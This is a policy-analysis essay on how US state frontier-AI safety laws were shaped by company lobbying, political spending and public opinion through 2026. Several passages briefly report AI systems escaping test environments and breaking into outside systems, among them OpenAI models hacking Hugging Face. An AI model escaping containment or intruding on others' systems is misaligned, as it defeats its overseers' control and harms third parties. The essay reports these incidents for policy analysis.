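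The Public Press's figures for fines and revenue are correct, but it overstates the contrast on stolen weights because it says the original act required companies to report every theft. The June text, which the Public Press had quoted a few months earlier, required a report only if there was "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That was still much stricter than requiring a report only after an injury.

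The Public Press also reported that 73 of the 79 letters sent to New York legislators supported the bill. The writers included AI safety groups, start-ups, venture capital firms and independent experts. Supporters were clearly better organised at this stage, at least in sending letters, and the legislature passed a strict bill. Hochul then weakened it in private negotiations, where letters to legislators counted for less. The letters are therefore some evidence that advocates could influence the legislature, but not the governor.

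A grant from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism supported the article that reported these findings. The article openly criticizes the industry and calls SB 53 California's "industry-preferred" law. Its main claims about the laws' text are sound, but it is less reliable on who caused the changes because it often infers the companies' influence from their lobbying at the time.

### The audit in Illinois

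Illinois's SB 315, which requires a yearly audit by an outside firm, passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill throughout. TechNet objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards to guide them.

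Legislators amended the bill to meet concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, Anthropic and Secure AI, the nonprofit that had co-sponsored SB 53. The amendments set out who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. They also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that private citizens could not sue under the act. CBS News did not report which group wanted which change.

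The later start may have reassured some legislators, but it can't explain why the audit requirement passed in Illinois and not in California, because California's audits would not have begun until 2030, two years after those in Illinois. The bar on private lawsuits can't explain it either, because the July version of SB 53 also let only the attorney general sue a developer for breaking the audit and disclosure rules, although whistleblowers could sue over retaliation.

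Didech, the House sponsor, said legislators had kept the audit because enough firms could do the work. House legal staff had advised on the question, and a group of legislators had looked into it and found qualified firms, both small specialists and large international accounting firms. A year earlier, people commenting on the draft report of California's expert group had worried that there were too few qualified auditors. The number may well have grown since then, but if a shortage had been the real objection, California's 2030 date would have resolved it by allowing more than four years for the number to grow.

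Advocacy does not explain the difference either, because Secure AI was involved in both states. Its policy director, Scott Wisor, helped shape the Illinois bill, and the group may be why the audit requirement reappeared so soon after California dropped it. But it had failed to keep the audit in SB 53.

Public concern had probably grown by 2026, after several incidents that Didech mentioned at the signing. This could explain why hardly anyone voted against the bill. It is a less convincing explanation for the audit, because few voters have a view on who should check whether a company follows its own safety framework. A legislature that wanted to look tough could have raised the fines instead, but Illinois kept them at New York's level.

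The positions of the largest developers had changed more clearly. In California, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only after the audit requirement was removed, and OpenAI never publicly supported the bill. In Illinois, both companies backed a bill that required an audit. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee in April 2026 that California, New York and Illinois could lead with aligned rules and "help create a de facto national direction of travel", as WTOP reported. TechNet could hardly claim to speak for the whole industry when two of the five companies covered by these laws were in favour.

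The companies' support may have been as much an effect of the bill's prospects as a cause of them. A company that expects a bill to pass has good reason to endorse it and ask for amendments, and Anthropic got some. The audit had also become a smaller burden. By 2026 California already required large developers to publish a framework and follow it, so the Illinois bill would require them to pay someone to check work they already had to do. In 2025 the audit had been one of many new duties, none of which the companies had experience with.

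The governors also differed. All five companies have offices in the San Francisco Bay Area, and a state commission had estimated that the AI industry could add more than $400 billion to California's economy by 2030. Newsom had already vetoed one safety bill, and his office took part in the talks that preceded the final cuts to SB 53. Pritzker had no comparable industry to protect, and on the day SB 315 passed he said he looked forward to signing it. But distance from Silicon Valley does not fully explain the difference, because Hochul also governs a state far from it and cut her state's law more heavily than California had cut SB 53.

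The most likely explanation is that the two developers accepted an audit and the governor was not asking for cuts, but one law can't show which mattered more. A better test would be a California or New York bill with an audit requirement and the same two companies' support. If the governor removed the audit anyway, the companies' consent would look less important.

The Illinois audit is also a fairly mild duty, which may have made it easier for the companies to accept. As Wisor pointed out, an auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, not whether the framework makes the model safe. A developer could therefore pass the audit and still release a dangerous model. Wisor wants the next law to have outsiders judge the risk itself, which would be much harder for the companies to accept.

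## Did AI companies want binding rules?

Within a few months, the Massachusetts senate was considering a proposal close to the law Wisor wanted. It would require big AI developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models. Anthropic and OpenAI had both backed the Illinois bill in May 2026. But in September, Anthropic was at odds with Google and OpenAI over the Massachusetts proposal, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

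A company commits itself to little by saying that it favours regulation, because regulation can mean anything from a requirement to publish a document to a ban on releasing a model. Which bills it supported, how early it supported them, and what it spent money on are better evidence of what it wanted.

### Who changed position, and when

OpenAI's position shifted the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in March 2025 it asked the federal government to override state AI laws that risked "bogging down innovation", according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025). That August, while lobbying Newsom over SB 53, OpenAI (2025) suggested that the United States might have struggled to win the space race if state rules had delayed the transistor.

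By the spring of 2026 OpenAI was supporting state bills, not all of them strict. In April it backed Illinois's SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for disasters that killed or seriously injured 100 people or did $1 billion of damage, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability*. A month later it backed SB 315. In July Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief of global affairs, praised the laws of all three states in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* and argued that if states copied one another they would create a "de facto national standard".

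In July 2026 two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), the incident did not trigger California's reporting rules, and OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. On August 21 the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. Under its proposal, developers would have to watch for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) points out that OpenAI had lobbied against the same law a year earlier.

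Anthropic's position changed less, but the company tended to act late. It came round to SB 1047 only after Wiener had made many of the changes it suggested. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on September 8, three days after the last big amendments. It first registered to lobby in New York in July 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025), and the legislature had passed the RAISE Act the month before. Sacks's claim that Anthropic was behind the wave of state bills therefore looks wrong for New York, at least for registered lobbying.

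The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has been the most consistent opponent of state AI rules. It opposed SB 1047, according to AINews' *Anthropic Backs California's AI Safety Bill SB 53*, and then SB 53. Its founders are the largest donors to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs that wants one federal framework to override stronger state rules, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called overriding state rules this way "too blunt", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026).

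| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | Federal preemption | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed, 2024 | Lobbied against it, August 2025; asked for a stricter version, August 2026 | Expressed support after the signing, December 2025 | Supported, May 2026 | Asked for it, March 2025; called matching state laws a good substitute, July 2026 | Bloomberg Government, Quiroz-Gutierrez, CBS News, Lehane |
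| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then leaned in favour, August 2024 | Endorsed, September 2025 | Expressed support after the signing, December 2025 | Supported, May 2026 | Opposed; funds a group that campaigns against it, 2026 | Anthropic, CBS News, Reuters |
| Google | Opposed, 2024 | Registered no position, September 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | California State Assembly |
| Meta | Opposed, 2024 | Registered no position, September 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | California State Assembly |
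| Microsoft | Unclear | Registered no position, September 2025 | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | California State Assembly |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed, 2024 | Opposed, 2025 | Backed a group that advertised against it, 2025 | Unclear | Its founders fund a campaign for it, 2025–26 | AINews, Citation Needed |

"Unclear" doesn't mean neutral. A large company can stay silent and let a trade association object for it, as TechNet did in Illinois.

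### Money pledged, raised and spent

Lobbying reports are a poor guide to what companies wanted from safety laws. Anthropic reportedly spent $200,000 on SB 53, about as much as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each spent on all their lobbying in Sacramento in the first half of 2025, according to Tech Oversight's *Countdown in Sacramento, Big Tech's Super PAC Surge*. But California's reports list the bills a company lobbied on, not how much it spent on each, so Anthropic's figure may include other work.

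The federal figures also don't show how much companies spent lobbying on frontier safety. Anthropic spent $1.6 million on lobbying in Washington in the first quarter of 2026, up from $360,000 a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, Meta spent $5.99 million, Google $3.57 million, Microsoft $2.69 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI's filing, for example, covered copyright, cloud computing, cybersecurity and privacy.

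The election money is much larger and its purpose is clearer.

| Network | Announced | Donations on record | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million | $80.8 million | $37.3 million on races for Congress by October 2026 |
| Public First Action | $80 million raised by the end of June 2026 | At least $40 million from Anthropic by October 2026; most other large donors undisclosed | $20 million by the end of June 2026 |
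| Meta's committees for state races | $65 million | Unclear | Unclear |

The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reported in February 2026 that Leading the Future planned to spend up to $125 million. Two weeks later, Axios' *The AI influence network's power players* (2026) reported the group's announcement that it had already raised more than that, although its filings for 2025 showed $50.1 million. Citation Needed counts $80.8 million in the filings, including $50 million from Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz and their firm, and $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna.

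The Brockmans had pledged another $25 million, but Greg Brockman told OpenAI's staff that he no longer planned to give it and that the matter had become "so much of a distraction" (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*). The withheld donation would explain more than half of the gap. Some of the rest may have gone to Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit that does not have to name its donors.

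Public First Action, on the other side, supports stricter rules and opposes preemption. It said on June 30 that it had raised more than $80 million, a quarter of it in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* attributes half of the $80 million to Anthropic, but this seems to combine figures from two different dates. A July article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office still put Anthropic's contribution at $20 million. The contribution had reached at least $40 million by October, according to Reuters, and the group's total had presumably risen by then too.

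Anthropic barred the group from spending its gifts on federal elections. This restricts the group less than it seems to, because the group can use Anthropic's money for staff and polling and spend other donors' money on campaigns. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that Amodei also gave $1 million of his own money to the group's super PAC network.

Neither side fully discloses its finances. Public First Action, a nonprofit that can keep its donors secret, had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs when Transformer looked at the filings in spring 2026. Because of Anthropic's condition, that money must have come from other donors, whom the public can't identify. Leading the Future named all its own donors, so Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* judged the safety side less open about its funding. The industry side has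 been less open about where its money goes. It routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), and in May the Campaign Legal Center, which works for stricter rules on money in politics, filed a complaint about payments of this kind.

The most widely quoted total comes from the same organisation. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers and their leaders have given more than $180 million to super PACs and undisclosed-donor groups ahead of the midterms. The main fact about this money is that the donors disagree, which the study obscures by presenting them as a small group of companies buying the policies they prefer. The gifts by Andreessen Horowitz, the Brockmans, Anthropic and Amodei, plus the $65 million that Meta announced, come to about $181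 million, though the study may have reached its total differently. If the study's total is made up of roughly these gifts, nearly a quarter of the money came from donors who oppose what most of the others want.

Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly and ran for Congress in 2026. It spent more on him than on any other candidate. Sledge puts the Leading the Future and Public First networks' combined spending for and against Bores at $21.3 million, so the Public First network, which supported him, probably spent more.

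OpenAI had expressed support for the RAISE Act while its president was paying for a campaign against the act's author. The company says the Brockmans gave personally. Brockman's gifts are better evidence of his own preferences than of OpenAI's, but a company can't expect people to ignore its president spending $25 million on one side of its main political question. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance, a group formed to oppose Leading the Future, told Reuters that some industry leaders "pay lip service to regulation" because they know what the public thinks. Leading the Future's spokesman said it wanted a strong national framework.

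### Did companies want to burden their rivals?

The state laws put their heaviest duties on only five companies, so those duties burden few rivals. According to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*, the Illinois act will probably apply to only a handful of developers for now, though it could reach more as computing gets cheaper and models grow.

It is hard to say how heavy the duties are, because companies describe the costs without giving figures. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it was referring to containing its models, and the state laws hardly regulate containment. Complying with SB 53 mostly means writing documents, following them and reporting accidents.

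Suppose a developer needs 20 extra staff at $500,000 each and pays $5 million for a yearly audit, so that compliance costs $15 million a year. A company with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.15 per cent of its revenue on compliance, while one that had just crossed the $500 million threshold would spend 3 per cent. The smallest company covered by the $100 million threshold that California considered in July 2025 would have spent 15 per cent.

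The best evidence for the moat theory is that the $100 million in this invented example came from Anthropic's own proposal. But training a frontier model takes more than 10^26 operations, which would have cost about $155 million in 2024. A developer that can spend that much on one training run won't go out of business over $15 million, whatever its revenue. Anthropic also endorsed the final bill, whose higher threshold exempted more of its potential competitors.

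OpenAI's request of August 2026 has revived the suspicion that large AI companies want rules that hold back smaller competitors. Darren Kimura, whose company AI Squared sells systems for controlling AI, told Fortune that monitoring during training could create a "moat" if the rule eventually reached smaller companies. He added that such protections might be needed anyway. In 2025, though, OpenAI had asked Newsom to spare small developers, and wrote that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." OpenAI gave up little by saying so, because SB 53 already exempted small developers from most of its duties. Even so, a company planning to use the law against start-ups would have been unlikely to ask publicly for them to be spared.

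Senator Scott Wiener's office said that SB 53 "codifies these voluntary commitments" by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For a company that was keeping its commitments, the law added the threat of a fine and removed the option of quietly stopping, but it also assured the company that competitors could not save money by stopping first. A company could want a binding rule for that assurance, without trying to shut out competitors or being especially altruistic. This explanation fits the large developers better than Sacks's theory does.

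The familiar duties also explain why companies fought SB 1047 much harder, since that bill could have stopped or delayed a release. If a new model earns $10 million a day, a two-week delay costs $140 million, more than nine times the yearly compliance cost in the example above.

### One national standard

OpenAI and the trade associations have responded to every bill by asking for one set of rules for the whole country. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Illinois legislators sought a "de facto" national standard at the urging of industry lobbyists.

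The quickest way to get a single set of national rules is for Congress to preempt the states. After the Senate dropped the ten-year ban on state AI regulation in July 2025, supporters tried to attach preemption to the yearly defence bill and failed again, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). President Trump's order of December 2025 then threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

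The White House also intervened against a single state bill, writing to the leader of Utah's Senate on February 12, 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to Doug Fiefia's safety bill. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The legislative framework that followed in March opposed any new federal body to regulate AI and favoured industry-led standards, according to Lennett's *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (2026). Together, these efforts would have displaced the state rules without putting a federal duty in their place.

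On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the first serious offer of a trade, a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, but not how people use them. In return, developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish a safety framework and hire a licensed auditor every six months. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). A 100-day violation could therefore have cost $100 million, compared with $1 million in California.

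OpenAI called the draft "a productive step forward" and said many of its provisions deserved support. It was therefore willing to consider a bill that would have set national rules, with twice as many audits as Illinois requires and far larger fines. A company that wanted as little regulation as possible would have objected. Others objected for different reasons. Unions and consumer groups rejected the draft within hours, a safety group told Roll Call that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (*Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze on state laws.

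The usual argument for preemption is the cost of following fifty sets of rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association estimates that preemption would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the association's economist expects from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the association's own assumptions. The compliance argument is particularly weak for frontier safety, because the three state laws are nearly the same. Preemption would instead protect developers from further laws, such as the one in Massachusetts. Lehane warned of "policy creep" if states added to the common elements.

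Obernolte and Trahan then split up their draft and put the safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on July 23. One clause barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In September Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents part of Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The two groups disagreed about whether federal law should stop states from adding stricter rules.

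On November 19 Trahan published an outline that made federal law a floor instead of a ceiling, so it would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in force. The new version would also require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. According to Lau and colleagues, Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Developers would lose most of what they stood to gain from the trade, because they would still face federal audits and Massachusetts could still add its own evaluations every four months.

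### The voluntary agreement

The White House accord of September 2026 offered companies the opposite bargain, a national standard with no penalties. Brockman signed it for OpenAI. Besides the audits, the signatories promised to keep their systems from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways.

Five weeks before the accord, OpenAI had asked California to require similar monitoring, so the accord was not its only response to the Hugging Face incident. But a voluntary agreement can still weaken a law. If California had accepted OpenAI's August 2025 proposal, a voluntary safety agreement with a federal agency could have replaced a legal duty.

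Companies may now have more reason to prefer a statute to a deal with the administration. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic, which took its models offline, and the government also delayed OpenAI's latest model, as Axios reported. Lehane complained of "an undefined federal process". Companies can plan more easily around a published law with known deadlines than around an official who can stop a release by letter, even if the law's written requirements are stricter.

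### Anthropic's motives

Self-interest could explain everything Anthropic did about regulation in 2025. SB 53 required little that the company wasn't already doing, and Anthropic endorsed the bill only after the audit requirement had been removed. Disclosure also helps a company that markets itself as safe, because customers can compare its reports with those of its competitors. Passing a mild law early makes a hasty one after an accident less likely, which matters to companies preparing to sell shares to the public, as Anthropic and OpenAI have been. Supporting the bill also won Anthropic praise from the legislators and safety groups that would write the next one.

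Anthropic's conduct in 2026 is harder to explain as a preference for cheap and predictable rules. California's mild template was spreading by then, and a company that wanted only such rules would have joined OpenAI in asking other states to stop there. Anthropic instead gave at least $40 million to a group that fights preemption, which helped keep states free to pass stricter laws that would also bind Anthropic. In the example above, $40 million would pay for more than two and a half years of compliance. Anthropic also supported the audit in Illinois, although it asked for changes. It did this while depending on the goodwill of an administration that wanted the state laws gone.

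The split over Massachusetts supports the same conclusion if Anthropic was the company in favour, as seems likely. But a company could want outside evaluations because it expects to do better in them than its competitors. Sincere concern and commercial advantage are both reasons to support the same policy here, as they were for Hendrycks and the auditors.

Separating these explanations would require seeing how Anthropic responds to a rule that would burden it more than its competitors, such as a duty to delay the most capable model on the market when that model is Anthropic's. The company's private comments on draft bills, which it could publish, would also help, especially if they show whether it asked California to drop the audit requirement in 2025.

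Trahan's rewrite provides a more practical test that applies to every developer. A company that mainly wants uniform rules should support a ceiling and lose interest once the bill sets only a floor. One that wants stricter rules should prefer the floor, even though it would also have to follow any further rules the states pass. The draft that OpenAI praised in July had the ceiling.

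## Did public opinion change votes?

Companies may have come to support regulation because they saw that voters wanted it, but voters had wanted it for years. In 2021, 37 per cent of Americans told the nonpartisan Pew Research Center that they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. The figure was 52 per cent in August 2023, a month before Scott Wiener published the outline of his first bill, and 52 per cent again in June 2026, when Pew surveyed 3,488 adults.

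Public concern about AI rose before the first state bills, as the public-demand explanation predicts. It then barely changed while California's governor vetoed one safety bill and signed another, New York's governor scaled back her state's bill, and Illinois's governor signed one with an audit requirement. A constant level of concern can't explain those differences, though a rise in the issue's salience might.

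### Support for regulation

Other pollsters found similar stability. In a Pew survey from February 2026, 63 per cent of adults thought AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). In October, after a summer in which AI models had broken into several outside computer systems, the share was 64 per cent in a poll by the Associated Press and the research group NORC (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

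Support for binding rules is higher still. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent of adults supported making AI developers meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. On a vaguer question in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66 per cent wanted more regulation, including 61 per cent of Republicans and 57 per cent of people who say they love the technology. Navigator is a Democratic-aligned project that also advises on political messages, but its results are close to those of pollsters with no such purpose.

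Polls on particular state bills are less trustworthy, because the people who paid for them usually supported or opposed the bill. Both sides polled Californians on SB 1047 in 2024. In a poll commissioned by the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm sponsored the bill, 77 per cent favoured requiring companies to test AI models for safety risks. The state chamber of commerce, which opposed the bill, told respondents in its poll that the bill would create a new regulator, that small start-ups might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines, and that companies might leave California. After hearing this, only 28 per cent supported the bill. Wiener removed the new regulator from the bill that same month.

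| Poll | Who paid | Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, May 2024 | Center for AI Safety | Californians | Should companies have to test AI models for safety risks? | 77% in favour |
| Chamber of commerce, August 2024 | The chamber | Californians | Support for SB 1047, after a list of its possible costs | 28% in favour, 46% against |
| Pew, February 2026 | Pew | 5,119 adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% too quickly |
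| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Quinnipiac University | Adults nationwide | Must developers meet independent safety standards, even if it slows them down? | 86% in favour |
| AP-NORC, October 2026 | AP and NORC | Adults nationwide | How important is it for the government to keep AI under human control? | About 80% extremely or very important |
| Navigator, October 2026 | Navigator | Adults nationwide | Should there be more or less regulation of AI? | 66% more, 12% less |

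The San Francisco Public Press reports an even larger majority for New York's RAISE Act, with 84 per cent of New Yorkers in support, but it doesn't name the pollster or give the question. Given the two California polls, this figure shows only that New Yorkers liked some description of the bill.

Pollsters with no stake in the answer also get different results from different questions. Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) asked registered voters which party would do a better job on AI, and the Democrats led by 42 per cent to 29. Two months earlier, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) had found no lead. In that survey, Pew asked adults which party they agreed with on AI, and 51 per cent said neither. Quinnipiac recorded "no difference" only when people volunteered it. Some voters may have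 moved towards the Democrats over the summer, but much of the lead probably came from people who would have chosen neither party if offered that answer.

Opinion on data centres, the large buildings that house AI computers, is just as easy to shift. In February and March 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 citizens and found 49 per cent opposed to a new one in their area and 30 per cent neutral. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported in May that seven in ten were opposed in a Gallup poll. Annenberg's neutral option may explain part of the gap. *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026) reports that attitudes also swing when a question links the projects to President Trump. In Rainey Center's *Data Centers* (2026), support rose by a net 31 points after voters heard that modern data centres recycle their water.

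The general demand for regulation is better established than any of these figures, since large majorities support regulation whoever conducts the poll. But the February survey by Gottfried and colleagues also found that 67 per cent of Americans had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, up from 62 per cent in 2024. People who expect regulation to fail may not give a politician much credit for passing it.

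### How much voters cared

Navigator Research has the best record of AI's salience because it has repeatedly asked people to choose the five issues the president and Congress should focus on. The share who included AI rose from 7 per cent in December 2025 to 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in October, when it was about the same as for crime and for taxes. Over the same period, from December to October, support for more regulation grew by only six points.

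Even 21 per cent is modest when people can choose five issues. Inflation was chosen by 61 per cent, jobs and the economy by 44 per cent and healthcare by 41 per cent. In July, Daniller and colleagues asked voters to name, in their own words, the one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss. Fewer than 4 per cent mentioned AI.

Congressional staff had noticed voters' lack of interest in AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) reports that in April only 6 per cent of senior congressional staffers expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in the midterms. Democrats and Republicans gave almost the same answer. Illinois legislators, who passed SB 315 in May, may have judged their own voters differently, but there is little sign that anybody expected AI to decide an election.

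Quinnipiac found that 71 per cent of voters preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails, but this does not necessarily show that the issue would change their votes. Its analyst Tim Malloy described the choice as one between a candidate who wants guardrails and one who is "more go, go, go", according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026). Real candidates also have a party and positions on other issues, such as abortion, so a lifelong Republican could prefer the candidate who wants guardrails in the poll and still vote for a Republican who is "more go, go, go".

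### The decisions of 2024 and 2025

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 although its supporters could cite favourable polls. He was in his second and last term, so Californians could not vote him out as governor. A year later he signed SB 53, which differed substantially from SB 1047. National concern about AI was no higher than before, at 50 per cent in Pew's June 2025 survey.

Hochul had more to fear from voters. She faced re-election in 2026, and signs of a backlash against data centres had appeared a month before she signed the RAISE Act. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) described data centres as a factor in the November 2025 elections in Virginia, New Jersey and Georgia. Fortune (2025) reported that many local voters objected to the centres, partly because of their demand for electricity.

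The RAISE Act does nothing about electricity, but the backlash may still have made a veto look unwise to Governor Hochul, because headlines about her vetoing AI regulation would have upset people angry about their power bills. The backlash gave her no reason to keep the $10 million fine or the duty to report more thefts of model weights, and she removed both, as Culpepper's argument would predict.

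Few people were following the proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws when the Senate voted 99 to 1 against it in July 2025, so the vote may be a less clear victory for public opinion than it looks. The House had already passed the ban inside a huge budget bill, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia said afterwards that she had voted for the bill without knowing the ban was there.

Much of the organised opposition came from officials whose powers the ban would have restricted. Letters against it came from 40 state attorneys general in May, about 260 state legislators in June and 17 Republican governors a few days before the vote. Child-safety groups and musicians also campaigned against it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, first agreed to a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter. She then abandoned the deal, saying its exceptions would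 not do enough to protect children and artists, and joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the ban.

With 53 Republicans in the Senate, the Democrats needed only four of them to remove the ban on state AI laws. Once the ban had clearly lost, nearly everyone voted to remove it, including Cruz. The final count therefore exaggerates the opposition to the ban, much as the 63 to 4 vote in 1906 exaggerated support for the food and drug bill. The pivotal Republicans had heard from Republican governors, and probably much less from ordinary voters. Public opinion helped indirectly, since no senator had to worry about defending a vote to let states protect children.

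### Children and chatbots

Unlike frontier safety bills, laws on chatbots and children had victims whom voters could name. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot made by Character.AI. She campaigned for California's SB 243, which Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, two weeks after SB 53. The law requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine.

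SB 243 lets people sue for at least $1,000 for each violation that harms them, while SB 53 leaves enforcement of its safety duties to the attorney general. Parents who have lost a child can tell a committee what a right to sue would have meant to them, but no frontier model has yet caused a catastrophe whose survivors could testify.

But victims and sympathetic parents did not get everything they asked for. On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children. Common Sense Media, which sponsored the stricter bill, had withdrawn its support for SB 243 after late changes weakened it. So even a bill on a familiar subject with strong public sympathy lost provisions in its final weeks, as SB 53 had. Voters' unfamiliarity with frontier AI therefore can't be the only reason the frontier laws have weak provisions.

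Identifiable victims also gave officials a way to act without a new law. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over claims that ChatGPT harms minors. They used consumer-protection law, following the model of an earlier case against Meta. In this area the public did act partly as consumers, since they could blame a seller for a product that injured its users.

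### The summer of 2026

Frontier safety had its own focusing events in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had entered real outside systems during security tests, and Google and Meta confirmed similar incidents. Nobody died, but the models had done things that safety researchers had warned about and most people knew from films. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, mentioned *Terminator* to the AP, but his main worry about AI was losing his job.

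In Navigator's polling, the share naming AI as a priority rose by four points in the eight months to August, then by ten points in the two months to October, which fits the timing of the break-ins. Opinions of AI changed much less. Quinnipiac found in September that 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. The break-ins seem to have made existing worries more urgent rather than creating new ones.

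Other worries grew during the same year and could also have been a cause. According to PBS, opposition to data centres in the Annenberg poll rose from 49 per cent early in the year to 61 per cent in the summer. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that the share of workers who feared that technology would make their jobs obsolete rose by seven points in a year, to 27 per cent. By September, candidates were also spending heavily on advertisements, many of which were about data centres.

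Companies responded to the change in public opinion faster than legislatures did. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access much like an employee's. Kalkar and colleagues attribute the promises to growing public and political pressure. They also note that disputes over what evaluators may publish began almost immediately, a common problem with promises that no law enforces.

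### Bores and Wiener

Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, lost a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026 after Leading the Future campaigned against him. Legislators elsewhere could have concluded that sponsoring a safety law would end their careers. They already had a similar example from two years earlier, when the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC spent $40 million to help defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio. Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties feared a repeat.

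Yet the advertisements against Bores attacked his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration authorities, and did not ask Manhattan Democrats to reject him for regulating AI. The group's general strategy was to talk about whatever moved voters and, if necessary, not mention AI at all. It was spending $8.2 million, so it presumably tested its messages, and it evidently did not think that opposition to AI safety rules would win votes.

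The winner, Micah Lasher, had once worked for the retiring congressman, which gave him advantages unrelated to AI. He later endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. The result is therefore poor evidence that voters disliked the RAISE Act, though it suggests that writing a popular safety law was not enough to win a seat in June.

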